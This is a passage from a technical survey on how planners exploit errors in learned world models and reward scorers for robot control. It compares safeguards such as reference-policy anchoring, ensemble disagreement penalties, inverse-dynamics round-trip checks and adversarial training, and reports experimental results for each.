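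### Small changes to actions, large changes of state

Suppose a balancing robot's lean, $s_t$, follows $s_{t+1}=1.2\,s_t+a_t$, so it grows by 20% at each step unless the robot corrects it. The reference plan starts at 0 and applies no action, so the state stays at 0. The table shows four deviations from this plan over 20 steps.

| Deviation | Squared distance | Shift in the final state |
|---|---|---|
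| 0.05 at every step | 0.05 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 with alternating sign | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.22 at the first step only | 0.05 | 7.1 |
| 0.22 at the last step only | 0.05 | 0.22 |

An L2 penalty is the same for all four. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the constant deviation would move the state by only 0.25, so a penalty tuned on a stable system can be far too weak on an unstable one.

Running the reference policy at every predicted state gives a better anchor than a plan computed in advance, provided that the policy can recover from a lean. Suppose the policy corrects its lean with $a=-0.7s$, and the planner's objective penalizes deviation from this response instead of from a fixed plan. A constant deviation of 0.05 then moves the state by at most 0.1, because the policy's corrections offset most of it. A policy cloned from demonstrations without any leaning may be unable to make these corrections.

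Whether a shift of 9.3 is dangerous also depends on the recordings. If the recorded policy applied no correction and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every action, its final states would have a standard deviation of about 5.8. A shift of 9.3 would then be 1.6 standard deviations, which would occur only occasionally. If the recorded policy always kept its balance, the model's training data contains no such state.

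Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the difference between the states that two policies visit. They work with a policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state while taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\,P_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the probability when the robot follows the policy $\pi$. A policy's average reward is the sum of $\mu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so two policies with similar occupancy measures earn similar rewards as long as the rewards aren't extreme.

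Two policies can choose similar actions in each state but spend their time in very different states. For example, a robot is holding a drawer handle and can't regain it after losing it. The reference policy loses the handle with probability 0.1% at each step, and a new policy loses it with probability 1%. While the robot still holds the handle, the KL divergence between the policies' choices is only 0.014. With $\gamma=0.99$, however, the share of time without the handle rises from 9% to 50%, and the chi-squared divergence between the two state distributions is 2.0.

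Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned reward and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference visits. The inequality behind Bakshi and Bose's bound then implies that the true reward rises whenever the predicted gain, in standard deviations of the learned reward under the reference, exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. For a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 2, the threshold is 0.85.

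In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language models, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising divergence from the reference policy in occupancy worked better than penalising divergence in actions. In some settings, they struggled to find an action penalty of any strength that prevented exploitation and still allowed a meaningful gain. They estimated the occupancy divergence with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' states apart.

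These experiments trained policies, which visited states by acting in the environment. A planner has only predicted states, and the predicted end state looked familiar for nearly all the adversarial plans on Wall and Cube. A penalty on visited states therefore suits a planner whose dynamics model is accurate but whose scorer may be wrong. If the dynamics model may be wrong, the planner also needs a penalty on actions, because the robot will carry those out even if the predicted states are wrong.

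### What a poor reference costs

On the HalfCheetah task, the cloned policy earned 412 and hard search with a perfect scorer earned 980, so a planner that never leaves the clone gives up a possible gain of 568. The best planner with a learned scorer in Bakshi and Bose's comparison earned 521, so most of that gain was unattainable with the learned scorers. In practice, an extremely strong anchor therefore gave up about 109, and this loss would grow if the scorer improved.

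The planner that earned 980 also sampled all its plans around the clone's. A mediocre reference doesn't confine a planner to mediocre returns if the planner can improve the action a little at each of 200 steps. The limit is more serious when the task requires something the reference hardly ever does, such as lifting the gripper over an obstacle. The cap on best-of-$N$ limits good plans as well as bad ones. If the reference produces the required plan once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-256 executes it at most 2.56% of the time, however accurate the model is.

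### Penalties for uncertainty

A planner can also penalize plans for which its model seems unreliable. The usual sign is disagreement in an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction with different random starting weights or samples of the data. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and to extrapolate differently elsewhere. PETS (2018) planned with an ensemble of dynamics models, and MOPO (2020), a method for training policies on recorded data, added a penalty for disagreement. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), MOPO subtracts $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each predicted reward, where $u$ is typically the largest standard deviation across the ensemble and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution.

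This penalty doesn't need a reference policy, and a plan can move far from recorded behaviour at no charge if the networks agree about it. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, use it in a planner and show when it guarantees a minimum true return:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\text{model}}\!\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big(r(s_h,a_h)-\lambda u(s_h,a_h)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model's predicted distribution of next states is always within $u$ of the true one, and moving the state by one unit changes the value of what follows by at most $L$. Each step can then add at most $Lu$ to the optimism, so a penalty of $\lambda u$ per step covers it if $\lambda\ge L$. With $\lambda=L=5$ and $u=0.1$, the total penalty on a 20-step plan is 10.

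The guarantee depends on disagreement being at least as large as the true error, which wasn't the case for Bakshi and Bose's scorers. In the worst case, the scorers' error spread was 2.8 times their disagreement. If the dynamics errors in the example were also 2.8 times the disagreement, a plan's optimism could reach 28 while the penalty stayed at 10.

Kim and Sreenath also filter the planner's predicted runs before training a policy on them, keeping only runs with high predicted return and low average disagreement. Across their simulated tasks, dropping either condition made the trained policy worse. This result supports the filter but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty during the search. An average can also hide a single bad step, since a disagreement of 1 at one step and 0 at the other 19 averages only 0.05.

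Tian and colleagues tested a disagreement penalty during the search. On Wall, they added four retrained predictors to the original one, and the success rate of CEM's final plan rose from 39% to 61%. All five predictors learned from the same faulty position labels, but the penalty probably still helped because the failing plans on Wall also use actions beyond the recorded range, where the predictors extrapolate differently.

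More caution doesn't always raise the true return. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot inside a world model. Stronger penalties narrowed the gap between the returns in the world model and the simulator, but also lowered the world-model return. A smaller gap means better predictions of how well the policy will do, but it doesn't show that the policy is good, since a robot that stands still could also have no gap.

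*EfficientTDMPC* (2026) separates averaging an ensemble's predictions from penalising its disagreement. Its planner searched from each of 512 stored states twice, once with one dynamics network and one value network, and once with the average over four dynamics networks and two value networks. Averaging made the planner less able to exploit an error in one network. The method also penalises disagreement when it repeats old searches to create training targets. Also applying the penalty to the searches that choose actions did not improve results on four humanoid tasks.

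In PL-MPC, by contrast, removing the disagreement penalty at decision time cut returns substantially, though each result comes from only three training runs. The two methods compute the penalty differently. Boyalakuntla and colleagues apply it to the value at the end of each plan and raise its weight when disagreement is high compared with recent searches. The weight is half its maximum when disagreement is at the recent average, and 88% of its maximum when disagreement is two standard deviations above that average. They describe disagreement as a proxy for the error, not a calibrated estimate of it.

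An uncertainty penalty also can't make up for a different penalty missing from the objective. The workshop paper *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) simulated a robot driving to a goal among 12 obstacles, 4 of them moving. The planner minimised the predicted final distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision for each risk term.

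| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The collision predictor is a small network trained on the recorded outcomes of past episodes. Wang concludes that penalizing disagreement made the planner less safe by steering it towards predictable places that weren't necessarily free of obstacles. The rise from 26% to 34% is uncertain, since its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points if the episodes are independent. It is much clearer that the penalty didn't help. Disagreement barely predicted collisions, with a correlation of only 0.11.

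Without a risk term, however, this planner's objective has no collision cost. Many of the original crashes may therefore come from an incomplete objective rather than from the planner exploiting the model. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty about the next state is a poor substitute for a collision cost, but weaker evidence about how well uncertainty penalties guard against false predictions. Wang also limits the claim to partly observed tasks with abrupt costs, and expects disagreement to work better where the robot observes everything and the dynamics are smooth.

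### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' *round-trip check* tests whether a plan's actions and predicted states are consistent. The world model predicts states from the planned actions. A second network, the *inverse-dynamics model*, estimates the actions that connect two consecutive predicted states. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the predicted states probably aren't a realistic result of those actions.

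Suppose a plan has a total movement of 8, and the world model wrongly predicts half the displacement that movement would cause. The inverse network was trained on real transitions, so it infers an action of 4 from the predicted displacement, and the squared mismatch is 16. For a planned movement of 2, the same error gives a squared mismatch of only 1. Penalizing the mismatch therefore discourages the large actions that exploit the error on Wall, even if nobody has identified the error.

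The check has to ask for something the states can reveal. These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same state. On TwoRoom, a network given the two states predicted the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, explaining 96% of its variance, but did no better than the average when predicting the individual actions. The check therefore compares only the sums. With $g$ for the inverse network and $S(b_t)$ for the sum of the actions in block $b_t$, a plan of $B$ blocks has the mismatch

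$$m(A)=\frac1B\sum_{t=0}^{B-1}\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-S(b_t)\|^2$$

The planner adds $\beta\,(\sigma_{\hat c}/\sigma_m)\,m(A)$ to the predicted cost, where $m(A)$ is the mismatch, and $\sigma_{\hat c}$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of cost and mismatch across the current candidates. This rescaling makes $\beta$ comparable between tasks. Tian and colleagues chose $\beta$ from four values using about 50 separate problems per task.

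| Task, world model and planner | Success alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM, CEM | 39% | 76% |
| Wall, DINO-WM, MPPI | 24% | 55% |
| Wall, JEPA-WM, MPPI | 56% | 94% |
| Cube, LeWM, CEM | 64% | 79% |
| Reacher, LeWM, CEM | 37% | 41% |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM, CEM | 67% | 52% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM, CEM | 100% | 92% |

On Wall with CEM, the check lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. It also kept the model's predicted costs informative for longer. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% without the check. The inverse network trained in 15 minutes or less and added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

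The last two rows show that the check has risks. CEM rarely loses solved problems there, so it has little to gain, and the penalty can steer it away from good plans. Across fourteen settings, the benefit rose with the planner's original adversarial rate (rank correlation 0.85), so it makes sense to measure that rate first and add the check only if the rate is high.

Replanning also changes how much the check helps. On Cube, the check raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%. On Wall, the increase was only from 88% to 89%, because the standard protocol already stops each search before the plans deteriorate.

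A planner can also exploit the inverse network. When Tian and colleagues extended CEM's search on Wall from 30 to 60 iterations, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. That is still well above the 28% without the check, but harder search evidently still finds errors that pass it. The check also can't detect a wrong prediction that is consistent with the planned actions. If the model correctly predicts the arm's movement but wrongly predicts that the gripper catches the bottle, the movement still matches the plan. The check can't detect errors in a learned reward either, because it doesn't use the reward.

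### Retraining the world model

If a planner keeps finding errors in its model, the model can be trained on the plans that exposed them. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this with a gradient planner in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They had it plan from the start of recorded trajectories to their end, executed the plans in a simulator, and fine-tuned the world model on what happened.

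They compared this with adversarial training, which needs no simulator. Adversarial training slightly changes the latent state and action in a recorded transition, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from these changed inputs. The table shows success rates on 50 problems per task, with replanning.

| Task | Original model | Trained on planned trajectories | Adversarial training | CEM with the original model |
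|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Training on the planner's own trajectories helped on only one of three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the gradient planner's main problem is that it gets stuck in poor plans because the predicted cost is uneven, and that more data doesn't smooth the cost. On Push-T, adversarial training made the predicted cost visibly smoother around the recorded plan. Unlike training on the planner's own trajectories, it also reduced the gap between predicted and true distance to the goal.

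The explanation is plausible but incomplete. They measured the gap on PointMaze, the one task where training on planned trajectories raised success by 20 percentage points, so this training evidently helped in some way the gap doesn't capture. They also fine-tuned for only one epoch, so it is unclear whether more rounds of planning and retraining would do better.

The results may not apply to CEM. In the PointMaze test, CEM showed practically no gap between predicted and true distance, which agrees with the adversarial rate of zero that Tian and colleagues found for the same world model and task. CEM doesn't follow the gradient, so a smoother cost should help it less.

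Adversarial training pairs a changed action with the recorded next state, which that action would not have produced exactly. Small changes make the model less sensitive to insignificant details, but large ones train it to make false predictions. Agrawal and colleagues found that success on the Wall task could fall sharply when they made the changes to the latent state too large.

Sometimes it is better to repair the data, as Tian and colleagues did on Wall, though someone has to find the fault first. Reading the corrected positions from the images worked about as well as taking them from the simulator, with success rates of 85% and 82%.

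### Labelling the planner's own episodes

For a learned scorer, the equivalent of retraining is to collect labels on episodes the planner produces. Bakshi and Bose had a budget of 500 synthetic drawer labels. They trained a scorer on 250 ordinary pairs, planned with it using MPPI, and used the other 250 labels on pairs of clips from the resulting episodes. Hard search earned 834 with the new scorer, compared with 504 with a scorer trained on 500 ordinary pairs.

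Their experiments also test an uncertainty penalty for comparison. The *cautious ensemble* rates each plan by the average of five scorers' ratings minus one standard deviation. In the next table, every row uses MPPI with hard search except the clone and the calibrated rule, which sets its own temperature. Successful runs are in brackets.

| Planner | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
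|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no planning | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| One scorer | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Average of five scorers | 611 (8/10) | not reported | 351 (6/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| One scorer, half the labels from planner episodes | 834 (8/10) | not reported | not reported |
| Cautious ensemble, half the labels from planner episodes | 975 (10/10) | not reported | not reported |
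| Calibrated chi-squared rule | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

On the drawer with synthetic labels, averaging five scorers helped a little, and subtracting their disagreement helped much more. Bakshi and Bose think this is because hard search leads the arm into unfamiliar states, which the scorers overrate by different amounts. With human labels, the scorers all lack the same information about close pairs, so they produce the same wrong ranking and the disagreement penalty doesn't correct it. The ensemble with this penalty opened the drawer once in 10 runs, and on the plate it did no better than a single scorer.

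Labelling the planner's episodes and penalising disagreement worked best together. The combination returned 975, matching a scorer trained on 2,000 ordinary labels, and was the only learned scorer in the table to beat the clone. The returns of 801, 834 and 840 are too close to rank with so few runs, although the calibrated rule succeeded more reliably than the relabelled scorer. The calibrated rule also had 100 extra rankings from the simulator, so it had more information in total.

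The relabelling result comes from one task and a synthetic labeller. A person who can't tell similar clips apart might provide less useful labels, but Bakshi and Bose didn't test this. Changing the scorer also changes the planner, which may then find new errors that the latest labels don't cover. Further rounds of planning and labelling could catch these errors, but the robot would have to carry out more bad plans.

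### Comparing the safeguards

The safeguards use different signals, so a planner can combine those whose blind spots differ.

| Safeguard | Signal needed | Errors caught | Errors missed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor to a reference policy | A policy and a penalty strength | Errors on plans unlike the policy's | Errors near the policy; heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty | Gains that lie far from the policy |
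| Clipping actions | The recorded range | Errors on unusually large actions | Bad sequences of ordinary actions | Useful large actions |
| Penalty on visited states | States the reference visits | Small deviations with large effects | False predictions of familiar states | A learned estimate of the divergence |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained networks | Errors that differ between networks | Errors they share; costs missing from the objective | More training and prediction |
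| Outcome predictor | Labels from real failures | Failures like those in the labels | New kinds of failure | Failures to learn from |
| Round-trip check | Recorded transitions | Predicted movement that contradicts the actions | Consistent false predictions; reward errors | Slightly slower planning; lost success where the planner was already sound |
| Adversarial training | The original recordings | Errors just outside the recordings | Errors further away; reward errors | Fine-tuning and another strength to set |
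| Data or labels from the planner's plans | Executed plans, and labels for a scorer | Errors the planner currently exploits | Errors that the next search finds; the labeller's mistakes | Bad plans carried out, and labelling time |
| Calibrated search strength | About 100 ranked pairs of proposals | A scorer that ranks proposals badly | Mistakes shared by scorer and judge | Gains from harder search |
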